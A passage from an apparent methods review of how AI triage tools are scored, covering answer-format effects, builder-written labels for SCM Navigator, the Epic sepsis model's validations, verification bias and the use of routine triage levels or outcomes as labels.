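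Their follow-up on small open models had more mixed results. With patient-style descriptions, free text raised the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B by 16.7 percentage points but lowered it by 10.0 points for Gemma 3 12B and 6.7 points for Qwen3-8B, though the Qwen3-8B drop could be due to chance. While a model was processing the description, a simple classifier could detect from its internal activity whether the case was an emergency, equally well in both formats. The signal was weaker at the point where the model chose a letter. Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that the format mostly affects how a model turns its reading of the case into an answer, though they can't exclude other differences.

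Gemma 3 12B sometimes gave conditional advice in free text, for example to go to the emergency department if blood pressure was above a certain value and to a clinic if it was lower. This may be the best answer when the description leaves out the blood pressure, but a scorer who has to convert it to a single letter must drop the condition.

Other studies do not show that free text generally removes undertriage. In AcuityBench, all twelve models undertriaged more often in free text than when choosing a letter, and their accuracy fell on cases labelled C or D. They often recommended calling a doctor first and listed the reasons for going to an emergency department further down. In the psychiatric study, the chatbots recognised slightly more emergencies in free text (96.2%, April 2026) than when choosing a letter (94.4%, March 2026).

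The argument about answer format is strong for the asthma case and for some models, but it is unproven for ChatGPT Health because the replication used other models. The Ramaswamy log lists a version of GPT-5 mini as the model behind the product, and in AcuityBench GPT-5 mini undertriaged 16.5% of cases when it chose a letter and 28.6% when it answered in free text. The 51.6% figure from Ramaswamy and colleagues is good evidence that the product failed on one asthma scenario under one set of instructions, but poor evidence of how often it misses emergencies.

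Both sides scored their models against the same labels, which no separate panel has tested yet. The asthma case without test results is labeled D only, like the full version, although it omits the oxygen, airflow and carbon dioxide measurements that Ramaswamy and colleagues cite as signs of impending respiratory failure. Some emergency physicians reading only the symptoms might accept C. AcuityBench could have settled this, but it converted the labels of all 78 ChatGPT Health cases directly, so none of its 20 physicians rated them.

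## What can labels show when the tool's builders wrote them?

In Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, three physicians labelled cases for a chatbot that someone else had built, but teams that build a triage tool often write the labels themselves. All six clinicians who rated the Sentinel readings work with the company behind the agent, and three of the SCM Navigator study's authors labelled the cases that their team used to develop the tool. Such labels can be sensible, but when the same people write the tool's rules and the labels, a mistake about which patients need care can appear in both and leave the score no lower.

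### The first phase of SCM Navigator

Wang and colleagues used 232 operations performed at Stanford between December 2024 and April 2025. Their panel of two attending physicians and a medical student labelled them in a synchronous review. The researchers also looked up what the hospitalist on duty had decided about each patient. They then ran the tool with five OpenAI models, aiming for 90% agreement with the panel before putting one into use.

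These are the scores against the panel's labels, from tests that ended in August 2025, with Affirmative and Maybe both counted as positive:

| | Accuracy (95% interval) | Sensitivity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| **Hospitalists' routine decisions** | 0.75 (0.72–0.77) | 0.55 (0.51–0.59) |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 0.71 (0.68–0.74) | 0.23 (0.17–0.29) |
| **GPT-4o** | 0.95 (0.92–0.97) | 0.94 (0.88–0.98) |
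| **o3-mini** | 0.96 (0.93–0.98) | 0.91 (0.84–0.96) |
| **GPT-4.1** | 0.94 (0.91–0.97) | 0.86 (0.78–0.93) |
| **GPT-5** | 0.94 (0.90–0.97) | 0.91 (0.84–0.96) |

The hospitalists and GPT-4o-mini never chose a patient the panel had ruled out, so their specificity was 1.0. The other four models rarely did, with specificities of 0.95 to 0.99. The team deployed o3-mini, partly for its cost and speed.

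The published rates are not quite consistent. The hospitalists' sensitivity of 55%, specificity of 100% and accuracy of 75% imply that about 56% of the patients were eligible. GPT-4o-mini's figures imply 38%, which also fits o3-mini's, although all the scores supposedly come from the same 232 patients. Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference. Perhaps the hospitalists' figures come from a different set of cases. If 38% is correct, hospitalists with the same sensitivity and specificity would have had an accuracy of 83%, and o3-mini's lead over them would shrink from 21 points to 13.

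### Five problems with the labels

Several things could make 0.96 too flattering, and the study is clearer about some than others:

| Possible problem | What Wang and colleagues report | What they do not report |
|---|---|---|
| The labels use the tool's own categories | The panel chose among Affirmative, Maybe and Negative, as the tool does | Whether the panel followed the tool's written criteria or its own judgement |
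| One team shaped both the criteria and the labels | The labellers were study authors, and some criteria came from Stanford's co-management physicians | Whether the labellers helped to write the criteria or the prompt |
| The team tuned the prompt on the cases it scored | The team refined its prompts during development, and the scores come from the development cases | Any separate set of cases that the team had not used |
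| The labellers knew the tool's answers | Nothing | Whether they saw the tool's answers, or the hospitalists' decisions, before labelling |
| The team gained from a good result | Deployment depended on reaching about 90% agreement | Whether anyone outside the team checked the labels |

They also give no agreement figure for the three labellers, as is usual after a synchronous review.

Shared authorship matters most where the written rules are unclear, because the authors know what they meant. Several lines of the prompt that Wang and colleagues published could confuse an outsider. Any history of hypertension counts as Affirmative. Well-controlled hypertension counts as Maybe, but only for patients who meet none of the Affirmative criteria, so read literally, the rules never allow a Maybe for it. Another line lists "chronic metabolic syndrome (CMY)" alongside two types of heart failure. CMY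 usually stands for cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, so the wording is probably a mistake. The prompt also omits chronic kidney disease, which is in the published table of criteria.

A model that followed this prompt would answer Negative for a patient whose only illness is kidney disease. That answer is a miss if the panel labeled from the published table but correct if it labeled from the prompt, and a reader can't tell which the panel used. The difference probably affected few labels, since many people with kidney disease also have hypertension or diabetes. The conflict over hypertension doesn't affect the scores, because they merge Affirmative with Maybe.

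The prompt also has lines that look like fixes for earlier errors. They include instructions not to mistake anxiety or insomnia for dementia, to disregard past cancer, and not to count premature ventricular contractions, a common kind of extra heartbeat, as a serious arrhythmia. Development cases are meant for fixing such mistakes. But if the team added a line because of a chart and then counted that chart towards the score, the score partly measures how well the team corrected errors it had already seen. Suppose a draft prompt got 23 of the 232 cases wrong, for an accuracy of 90%, and the team fixed 14 of them with specific lines. Accuracy on those 232 charts would rise to 96%, but accuracy on new patients might rise just as much or not at all.

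Picking the best of several versions also inflates the score by luck, though less. If a team tried ten prompts that were each truly 90% accurate and made unrelated mistakes, the best would average about 93% on 232 cases. Versions of one prompt share most of their mistakes, so the inflation would be smaller.

It is also unclear what the panel could see. Wang and colleagues limited a later review of disputed cases to information available at the time of triage, but they describe no such limit for the 232 labels. A past patient's chart often contains notes by the co-management team, and a panel that read them would tend to label the patient eligible. That could help explain why the hospitalists never chose a patient the panel had ruled out.

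The team members had built SCM Navigator and needed a good score to launch it. Even honest reviewers in that position can favor the tool in close cases, especially if they know its answer. The team's stake does not seem to have been mainly financial, and the published disclosures mention no investment in the tool.

### What 0.96 measures

The score is still informative. GPT-4o-mini, one of the five models, found only 23% of the patients the same labels marked as eligible, so a model could not score well just because the builders had written the test. The 0.96 shows that o3-mini can read an anaesthetist's free-text note, recognise the listed conditions and apply the rules much as the team interprets them, all of which a triage tool must be able to do.

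The tool matches the Stanford panel on 96% of cases, but its agreement with clinicians outside the team depends on how often they would choose the panel's labels. Suppose an outside panel would give the same yes-or-no answer as Stanford's on 85% of cases, a figure invented for illustration. The tool would then match the outside panel on 81% to 89% of cases. It would reach 89% if the two panels differed on every case where the tool differs from the Stanford panel, and 81% if they differed on none of those cases. Wang and colleagues collected no data that could replace the invented 85%.

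### Did the hospitalists miss patients?

Wang and colleagues describe the hospitalists' routine decisions as "relatively error-prone". If the panel's labels are right, the hospitalists overlooked nearly half of the patients who should have had co-management, and that would be a strong reason to use the tool. But the hospitalists were deciding whom to take on the next day, and they may have passed over some eligible patients whom the surgeons could manage without them.

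The hospitalists turned down some patients whom the panel accepted, but never accepted a patient whom the panel turned down. If the hospitalists were using considerations that the written rules lacked, those considerations must have been reasons to say no. For example, Stanford's co-management service does not see patients in intensive care or on several other wards, and the prompt mentions neither restriction.

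Missed details would produce the same pattern, because a busy physician who doesn't notice a past stroke will say no. A stricter standard for what counts as a complicated patient would also produce it. When Wang and colleagues later reviewed charts from live use, they found examples of all three explanations, but that review can't show how common each was among the 232 earlier cases.

In a fairer comparison, several hospitalists would have applied the same criteria to the same notes as the model, with time to read them. Their scores would have measured how well people apply the criteria when that is the task. The gap between those scores and the 0.75 would have roughly measured the effect of everything else that goes into a routine decision, including haste and staffing.

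### Why builders should still write some labels

A physician from another city would not know where Stanford's co-management service works, or that an outside medical group looks after some of the surgical patients. Labels from a national panel could therefore be wrong for this hospital, even if they were more independent.

Outside review would also take a lot of time. Three reviewers would spend 348 hours on 232 charts if each chart took 30 minutes, as it did for Klusty and colleagues' experts. The Stanford panel may have worked faster, since much of the evidence is in one pre-operative note. Outsiders would need permission to read confidential records.

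The best argument for in-house labels is that they help a team repair its rules. If two people who wrote the hypertension rule disagree about a patient, they have found a fault in the rule and can rewrite it the same day. An outside reviewer would probably return a label weeks later without the reasoning behind it. Builders are therefore well suited to labelling the cases used for development, but not necessarily those used for the final score. In SCM Navigator's first phase, the same cases were used for both.

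### The Epic sepsis model

Wang and colleagues report no outside check of their labels, so the best evidence on how reliable builders' scores are comes from a different kind of tool. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a model that repeatedly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection, and patients do better if treatment starts early. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model. Epic chose the definition of sepsis, built the model and reported its performance, though it did not use a panel of chart reviewers.

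Researchers usually grade such models by the *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (AUROC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays in their own hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 6,971 stays, including 843 of the 2,552 that involved sepsis, for a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%.

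Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traced the gap to Epic's labels in an interview for *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the university's health policy institute, IHPI. Epic had counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and billing practices vary. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians would recognise, and, as Singh put it, "we know that clinicians miss sepsis". He did not think Epic had miscalculated, only that the two teams had defined sepsis and its onset differently.

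The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could improve because a physician had begun treatment, which is no help to that physician. SCM Navigator has a milder version of this problem if its panel's labels and its prompt were based on the same list, since its score would then partly reflect agreement with that list.

### Labels or patients?

Michigan's patients differed from those in Epic's data, so the fall from about 0.8 to 0.63 does not by itself measure the effect of the labels. Later studies changed one thing at a time:

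| What changed | What stayed the same | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Which predictions counted: all, those before sepsis criteria were met, those before treatment too | Epic's first model, same hospital | 0.87, 0.62, 0.47 |
| Definition of sepsis | Epic's second model, same patients | 0.85, 0.89, 0.94 |
| Where patients were: emergency department, ward, intensive care | Epic's second model, same definition | 0.90, 0.82, 0.76 |
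| Health system | Epic's second model, adjusted at each site, same definition | 0.82, 0.85, 0.90, 0.92 |

The top row comes from *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), in which Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues examined 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital. When they counted every score up to discharge, the model looked better than Epic had reported. When they removed scores from after the patient met the criteria for sepsis, it looked about as poor as in the 2021 study. When they also removed scores from after clinicians had ordered tests or treatment, it was no better than chance. Clinicians had acted before the criteria were met in 85% of the sepsis cases. Part of the drop may be because the model has less information early in a stay. Even so, the choice of cutoff changed the result by 0.40, twice the widest gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's.

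The next two rows come from Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (April 2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. They ran Epic's second model on 198,494 hospital visits in the Mass General Brigham system in Massachusetts and scored it against three official definitions of sepsis. One is common in research, one is for national surveillance, and one is based on a federal quality measure. Only the labels could have produced the spread from 0.85 to 0.94, because the patients and the model's scores were identical.

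The model scored 0.89 on the research definition, which its builders had used to train it, but 0.94 on the quality measure's definition. Average precision was highest under the research definition, at 0.24 compared with 0.16 and 0.11 under the other two, partly because sepsis was more common there. A team can therefore choose the definition or metric that makes its tool look best, even if it wrote none of the labels.

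Which patients were included mattered at least as much. Under the research definition, the AUROC was 0.89 for all visits but 0.75 for people admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of the visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department. Very few of those patients had sepsis, and they are fairly easy to rank below the sick patients, which raises the overall AUROC. An outside test on admitted patients alone could therefore produce a much lower AUROC than the builder's, even with the same labels.

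*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, February 2026) covered 227,091 hospital visits at the health systems in the last row. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 for its second model, so this time the independent results were about as good as the developer's or better. Epic had moved to the research definition, changed the type of model and let each hospital retrain it on local patients. Better labels may well have helped, but nobody can say how much, because Epic made all three changes together.

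Wong and colleagues also ran Epic's first model on the same visits and found AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84, depending on the site. At one health system, it reached the top of Epic's original range under a definition Epic had not chosen. Dutta and colleagues cite another outside team that obtained 0.83 using diagnosis codes as labels, much as Epic had. Both results suggest that Epic's original figures were achievable with suitable patients or labels, and that the 2021 study had neither.

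An independent test can also depend on the builder's decisions. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues left out scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet. This excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a blood count was available, who made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the site. At Michigan, where the figure was 30%, they set the alert threshold to catch 60% of the remaining cases. If the excluded patients count as missed, the model caught only 42% of all cases. A hospital that wants to know what share of its septic patients the model will flag needs the lower figure.

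Wong and colleagues also point out that clinicians could see the second model's alerts. An alert might lead them to order the cultures and antibiotics that the research definition counts as signs of infection, and so help produce the label that the alert was then checked against. Sepsis rates did not rise after the switch, which is somewhat reassuring. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from clinicians.

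Triage labels from a panel differ from sepsis labels from a database, so the size of these effects won't carry over to SCM Navigator. If another hospital tested the tool with its own panel and patients and the score fell, the hospital couldn't tell whether the panel or the patients caused the drop unless its panel and the original one had labeled the same charts.

### Outside reviewers, sealed charts and a second panel

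Outside reviewers have no stake in the tool, but what they measure depends on their instructions. If they receive the builders' manual, they mostly test whether the tool follows it. With no guidance, they may disagree with the tool because they don't know how the hospital works. One solution is to ask them separately whether each patient meets the written criteria and whether a hospitalist should help with the patient's care. Low agreement with the tool on the criteria would point to a reading error. Low agreement only on the question about care would suggest that the criteria are wrong, or that the outsiders practise differently.

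A *sealed test set* is a group of charts that nobody uses while writing the rules or the prompt, and that the team opens once, when the tool is final. It prevents the team from testing its fixes on the same charts that prompted them. For example, Dutta and colleagues trained their local version of the model on about 250,000 visits from early 2023, kept it unchanged, and tested it on visits from March to August 2024. They had a stake in the result because they had trained the model themselves, but they could not have adjusted it to fit visits that had not yet happened.

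Sealing charts doesn't correct mistaken rules, because a panel that misjudges a type of patient will misjudge that type in the sealed charts too. A sealed set can also be too small to measure sensitivity precisely. If Wang and colleagues had set aside 100 of their 232 charts, about 38 would have been eligible, and a tool that caught 35 of those would have a 95% interval for its sensitivity from 79% to 97%. The tool sorted 6,193 operations in its first months of live use, so new charts were easy to find, and labeling more of them would mainly have taken reviewers' time.

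The easiest remedy is to collect independent first ratings, where each reviewer writes down an answer before any discussion and without seeing the tool's output. The team can then publish an agreement figure, and readers can see how often the student changed answers after talking to the attendings. These ratings can't reveal a belief that all three reviewers share, which is a serious limit when they work in the same department.

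A second panel can reveal such a belief if its members did not help build the tool. Having the panel label even a random sample of the 232 charts would give a rough estimate of how often another group of hospitalists would choose the same label, which the calculation above that turned 0.96 into 0.81 to 0.89 was missing. Hospitalists from the same service would know the local rules but might share the builders' habits, while hospitalists from elsewhere would have neither, so a team that has the resources could learn something from each.

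### What STARD-AI and the FDA ask for

The main reporting standard for studies of this kind appeared in September 2025, when Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025) published *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. It covers what researchers should disclose, and leaves them free to choose their reviewers. Under the STARD-AI checklist, researchers should report:

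- who labelled the data, with their experience and background, and whether they did so during care or afterwards
- the reference standard in enough detail for others to repeat it, and the reason for choosing it over any alternatives
- how they defined its categories, and whether they did so in advance
- whether the people who set the labels could see the tool's results or other clinical information
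- how many cases they used for training, validation, testing and outside evaluation
- how they handled indeterminate labels
- funding and commercial interests

Wang and colleagues supplied some of this for SCM Navigator's first phase, including who the labellers were and that they co-authored the study. Full answers to the other items would fill most of the blanks in the table of problems above, such as whether the panel saw the tool's output. But the checklist doesn't cover agreement between reviewers or whether the labellers helped to build the tool. A team could complete it without reporting either, though it might mention a role in the project under "background".

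The FDA's recommendations are in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a nonbinding draft from January 2025 marked "Not for implementation". The draft concerns companies that apply to market a medical device. Wang and colleagues mention no such application for SCM Navigator, which Stanford built for its own use.

Part of the draft covers "labeling", which here means the packaging, instructions and other written material that comes with a device. The FDA recommends that this material describe the criteria and expertise used for the clinical reference standard, separately for the development and test data. It should also give the data source, study sites and sample size for each dataset. Every performance estimate should have a confidence interval, and manufacturers should generally break results down by patient characteristics and geographic site.

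Describing the development and test data separately would make it harder to present a score like the 0.96 without disclosing that the two sets were the same. But the draft's list for labeling does not include reviewer agreement or the reviewers' ties to the manufacturer. A company could write "consensus of three board-certified physicians" when all three were its employees, so a hospital considering a tool should ask who the reviewers were.

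## Can routine decisions or patient outcomes replace a review panel?

A hospital that runs a triage tool collects possible labels every day without chart review. Its records include what staff decided about each patient, who went to intensive care and who died. These labels are cheap and plentiful, and they don't come from the people who wrote the tool's rules. But staff make their decisions to run a ward, often with the tool's answer on the screen, and a patient's outcome depends partly on how well the hospital treats them.

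### SCM Navigator after the launch

SCM Navigator went into daily use at Stanford on 22 September 2025. From then on, Wang and colleagues scored it against the Yes or No that hospitalists recorded during normal work. By February 2026 the tool, running on o3-mini, had sorted 6,193 operations, and 14 of the service's 16 hospitalists had taken part. In the March 2026 results, the tool's sensitivity against their decisions was 0.94 (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 0.96). Its specificity was 0.74 (0.71 to 0.77), down from at least 0.95 against the panel. (The study's discussion gives 78%, apparently because it counts only Affirmative flags as positive there.)

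In the first phase, hospitalists' routine decisions identified only 55% of the patients whom the panel considered eligible. The second phase used decisions of that kind as the reference label, and this change alone could explain much of the drop in specificity. If the panel would call 380 of 1,000 patients eligible (the share implied by o3-mini's first-phase scores), and hospitalists chose 55% of those 380 and nobody else, they would say Yes to 209 patients and No to 791, including 171 whom the panel would have accepted. A tool that agreed with the panel about every patient would then have 171 false alarms and a specificity of 620/791, or 78%.

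Sometimes the hospitalists were the better judges, though. They declined 203 flagged patients, and for 52 of these they cited a level of care or a primary service that co-management does not cover. A panel using the written criteria, which omitted these limits, could easily have called these patients eligible.

The harder problem is that the hospitalists could see the tool's answer before giving theirs. A hospitalist who had overlooked a patient's atrial fibrillation might read the tool's explanation, check the chart and answer Yes, which is good for the patient but also raises the tool's score. A hospitalist who trusts the tool might also accept a Negative without opening the chart, and if that answer was wrong, the miss would be recorded as a correct answer. Hospitalists were meant to compare the tool's answer with their own reading of the chart. Wang and colleagues do not report how often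 this happened, but they do report that many physicians who gave no feedback still used the tool as a first screen.

A hospital could separate these effects by hiding the tool's answer for a random share of patients and comparing the two groups. Hospitalists could not copy the tool's answer when it was hidden, but they would probably say Yes to fewer eligible patients, as they did before the launch.

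### Patients without a label

Hospitalists recorded a decision for only 1,077 of the 6,193 operations (17%). They did so for 30% of Affirmative flags and 34% of Maybes, but 13% of Negatives. Wang and colleagues excluded operations without a recorded decision when they calculated the tool's scores.

This is *partial verification*, in which only some of the patients who had the test under study get a reference label, and the test's result influences which ones. According to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of methods, leaving out the patients without a label makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low when positive results are checked more often. This happens because missed cases are all among the negatives, which are less likely than positives to get a label.

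The standard correction, which Begg and Greenes proposed, estimates what the hospitalists would have said about everyone. It takes the share of Yes answers within each flag and applies it to all patients with that flag. Wang and colleagues did not make this correction, so the last column below and the corrected scores that follow are a recalculation from the counts in their supplementary table:

| Flag | All patients | With a decision | Hospitalist said Yes | Estimated Yes among all patients |
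|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Affirmative** | 1,429 | 435 | 272 (63%) | 894 |
| **Maybe** | 153 | 52 | 12 (23%) | 35 |
| **Negative** | 4,611 | 590 | 19 (3%) | 148 |
| **Total** | 6,193 | 1,077 | 303 | 1,077 |

(That the two bottom-row totals both come to 1,077 is a coincidence.)

Among patients with a decision, the tool flagged 284 of the 303 whom hospitalists wanted, for a published sensitivity of 0.94. Among all patients, it would have flagged 929 of 1,077, a sensitivity of about 0.86. Specificity would rise from 0.74 (571/774) to about 0.87 (4,463/5,116). Over five months, the tool would have missed nearly 150 patients whom hospitalists wanted, rather than the 19 recorded, but it would have flagged only about 13% of those they did not want, rather than 26%.

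The predictive values hardly change. About 59% of flagged patients would get a Yes, compared with 58% in the published results, and 97% of Negatives would still be right. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) explain in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* that predictive values are not affected by the bias when only the test result affects who gets checked, because each is calculated among patients with the same test result.

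All of this assumes that, within each flag, the hospitalists chose at random which patients to give feedback on. De Groot and colleagues point out that nobody can test such an assumption with the data at hand, because the information needed is missing. It may not hold here. Wang and colleagues suspect that enthusiastic physicians gave more than their share of the feedback. Each hospitalist also has a home surgical service, so the most enthusiastic ones may have supplied labels mostly for one service, such as neurosurgery. A hospitalist who disagrees with a Negative also has more reason to fill in the form than one who agrees.

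If that last habit was common, the Negatives without a decision contain fewer missed patients than those with one. Sensitivity would be about 0.92 if the rate of Yes answers among the Negatives without a decision were half the rate among those with one, and about 0.77 if it were twice that rate. The correction also doesn't improve the labels, so even a perfectly corrected figure would measure agreement with hospitalists who could see the tool's answer.

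The corrected sensitivity is also subject to chance, because each Negative with a decision stands in for about eight patients. The 95% interval for the 3% of Yes answers among Negatives runs from about 2% to 5%, which by itself puts the corrected sensitivity anywhere from 80% to 91%. The correction becomes unreliable when there are fewer recorded misses. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of a scan that 500 people have. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of them have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and 5 have cancer. The biopsied patients alone give a sensitivity of 91%, and the correction lowers it to 57%. If the biopsies had found one cancer among the normal scans instead of five, the corrected figure would have been 87%.

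Another approach is to calculate the worst case. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* (Vassallo, Delfino and colleagues, 2026) tested DAIRET 2.0, software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. An ophthalmologist graded the photographs without seeing the software's output. Of the 1,085 examinations, 33 had no complete report. In the October 2026 results, DAIRET flagged all 25 patients known to need a specialist, but it had also cleared 15 of the 33 patients without a full report. If one of those 15 needed a specialist, sensitivity was 96.2%, and if all 15 did, it was 62.5%.

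That range is informative because only 3% of the examinations lacked a label. At Stanford, 83% of operations lacked one, and the same calculation gives a sensitivity between 7% and 99% for SCM Navigator. Any useful estimate from those data therefore requires an assumption about why hospitalists filled in some forms and left others blank.

*Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria*, a study of screening for rheumatic heart disease, avoided most of this trouble by giving a full heart scan to every child with a positive screen and to a random sample of children with a negative one. At least two members of a blinded expert panel read each scan. For the remaining children, the researchers used *multiple imputation*, which fills in each missing answer many times with plausible values based on similar children. The spread between versions shows how uncertain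 the result is. Stanford's software could have done something similar by picking one Negative in eight at random each evening and requiring a decision. That would have produced about as many Negative labels as the hospitalists volunteered, without the guesswork about who volunteered them.

Where panel labels are missing, an evaluation could use a label that is easier to obtain, for example by counting a Negative as correct if no surgeon later asked for a hospitalist. De Groot and colleagues call this *differential verification* and warn against treating the two kinds of label as equivalent. They describe a study of a simple elbow test for fractures, in which patients who failed the test were due an X-ray and those who passed were due a phone call a week or so later. However, 181 patients who passed got an X-ray anyway. De Groot and colleagues assumed that these were a random sample of everyone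 who had passed, and used them to estimate what X-rays of the whole group would have shown. The estimated share of the group without a fracture fell below the 97% that the test needed to be useful.

### The triage level already in the record

Emergency departments have fewer gaps because a nurse or physician gives nearly every patient a triage level on arrival. The value of these levels as reference labels depends on how often they are right.

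In *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2025) gave several models the transcripts of 1,057 conversations between triage nurses and patients at three Korean hospitals. The models had to tell urgent patients (level 3 on the five-level Korean scale) from non-urgent ones (levels 4 and 5). The data contained no patients at levels 1 or 2. The nurse's level was the gold standard. To check it, two emergency physicians rated 50 randomly chosen cases without seeing the nurse's level, and a third settled their differences. The physicians agreed with the nurse on 46 cases (kappa 0.793, 95% confidence interval 0.601 to 0.985) and rated the other four as more urgent than the nurse had.

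Lee and colleagues take this as support for the nurses' labels, and overall it is, but the four disagreements probably all involve patients the nurses had rated non-urgent. The published kappa matches what would result if the physicians had moved four of the 14 patients at level 4 or 5 up to level 3. If so, the physicians agreed with every "urgent" label in the sample but disagreed with 4 of the 14 "non-urgent" labels (29%, 95% interval 8% to 58%).

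This matters for specificity, which depends entirely on the non-urgent labels. In the September 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro called 227 of the 296 non-urgent patients urgent, for a specificity of 23%. Even if 29% of those 296 labels were wrong and Gemini was right about every one of those patients, its specificity would rise only to about 33%, so label errors at that rate can't account for most of the false alarms. The highest accuracy without worked examples in the prompt was 73.8%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, only slightly above the 72.0% that a program would score by calling every patient urgent.

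The nurse's level also reflects facts that the transcripts left out. In 36 cases, GPT-4.1 and the two Gemini 2.5 models all assigned the same level, which was less urgent than the nurse's. Twelve of those patients came with a referral from a clinic or another hospital, which the transcripts did not mention.

Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, used far more patients and checked none of the labels. Their data cover 39,375 visits to a hospital in Thessaloniki, where one of 25 emergency physicians gave each patient an ESI level on arrival and asked a senior colleague when unsure. In the February 2026 results, DeepSeek v3.1 came closest to the physicians, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.467 (95% confidence interval 0.457 to 0.476). Gemini 2.5 reached 0.465, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.402 and GPT-5 Instant only 0.176.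 (The study's abstract puts Claude Sonnet 4 level with DeepSeek, but its results table and a direct comparison of the two do not.)

The interval is narrow because the sample is enormous. It accounts for chance variation in which patients turned up that year, but not for mistakes in the physicians' ratings. Another 39,000 visits would narrow it further without reducing the uncertainty from those mistakes. No patient had a second, independent rating, so the data can't show whether 0.467 is far below what another physician would have scored. In the studies of established triage scales described earlier, weighted kappas between staff ran from about 0.67 to 0.84, which suggests that it is. Having a second physician rate a few hundred randomly chosen patients would have settled the question with modest extra work.

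Some checks would need no new ratings. Each physician rated about 1,575 patients on average. If patients reached physicians roughly at random, each physician should have rated a similar share of patients as urgent. Large gaps, like those among the Sentinel reviewers, would show how much a patient's label depended on who was on duty.

The physicians' judgement may also have leaked into the models' input. Nedos and colleagues gave the models vital signs only where staff had recorded them, and most of the missing ones belonged to patients who were clearly not very ill. A missing value could therefore be a clue to a low-urgency label, regardless of the patient's symptoms. The DeepSeek score also leaves out 9.6% of the model's answers, which the researchers dropped because they named a clinic that didn't exist or ignored the required format.

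### Outcomes

Checking triage levels against later events can give the opposite result from checking them against physicians' judgments. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026) cites a study of more than 5.3 million American emergency visits that compared ESI levels with the care patients went on to need. It found that 32.2% of levels were wrong, with 28.9% of visits overtriaged and 3.3% undertriaged. The Korean physicians found only undertriage. The patients and triage scales differed, but so did the standard used to judge the levels. Physicians reading a triage conversation consider what might go wrong, including harms that never happen and so never appear in the later record.

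Outcomes don't require anyone to judge the case afterwards, and death is the clearest example. But intensive care depends on bed numbers and local habits, and admission is itself a physician's decision. Nedos and colleagues also scored their models on predicting admission, using the same physicians' decisions as labels, and the models' ranking changed. Claude Sonnet 4 came first, with a kappa of about 0.46, and DeepSeek fell to about 0.37.

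The main difficulty with using outcomes as labels is that good triage changes them, which led Heerschap and colleagues to reject them as their main measure. Suppose 100 patients arrive with an illness that will put them in intensive care unless they get early treatment. Nurses recognise 80 of them, and early treatment keeps half of those 80 out of intensive care. The 20 they miss all end up there. If intensive care is the label, only 60 patients count as urgent, and the nurses recognised 40 of them, so their sensitivity appears to be 67% instead of 80%. If the hospital improves its treatment until three-quarters of the 80 avoid intensive care, the nurses' apparent sensitivity falls to 50%, though their triage hasn't changed. A tool that made the same choices as the nurses would have its sensitivity underestimated in the same way.

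A similar choice arises with appendicitis. De Groot and colleagues explain that a laboratory can find inflamed cells in an appendix that would have healed without treatment, whereas following the patient shows whether they recovered without surgery. The two methods define appendicitis differently, and both definitions are valid. In triage, an outcome label defines urgency by what happened to the patient, while a panel's label defines it by what a careful clinician should have feared.

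Wong and Wong scored one tool both ways. The tool runs on DeepSeek-V3 and looks up sections of Hong Kong's triage guidelines and similar cases among 3,000 past visits before choosing one of five categories. For the panel's labels, two senior triage nurses independently rated 236 visits from 2023, using only what the triage nurse had written at the time, and a third nurse settled their disagreements.

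For the outcome labels, the researchers sorted 226 of the patients into three tiers, leaving out 10 who had gone home without seeing anyone. The top tier, with 13 patients, had signs of life-threatening illness, such as emergency surgery, death or dangerously abnormal vital signs. The middle tier, with 117, needed hospital admission or substantial treatment such as a drip. The other 96 needed neither. A triage category of 1, 2 or 3 counted as a flag, and patients in the top two tiers were the ones to catch. These are the 2026 results:

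| | DeepSeek-V3 with look-up | DeepSeek-V3 alone | Nurse on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same category as the panel | 80.2% | 54.2% | not reported |
| Weighted kappa with the panel | 0.902 | 0.801 | not reported |
| Top two tiers flagged | 124 of 130 (95.4%) | 122 of 130 (93.8%) | 117 of 130 (90.0%) |
| Lowest tier left unflagged | 77 of 96 (80%) | 66 of 96 (69%) | 78 of 96 (81%) |

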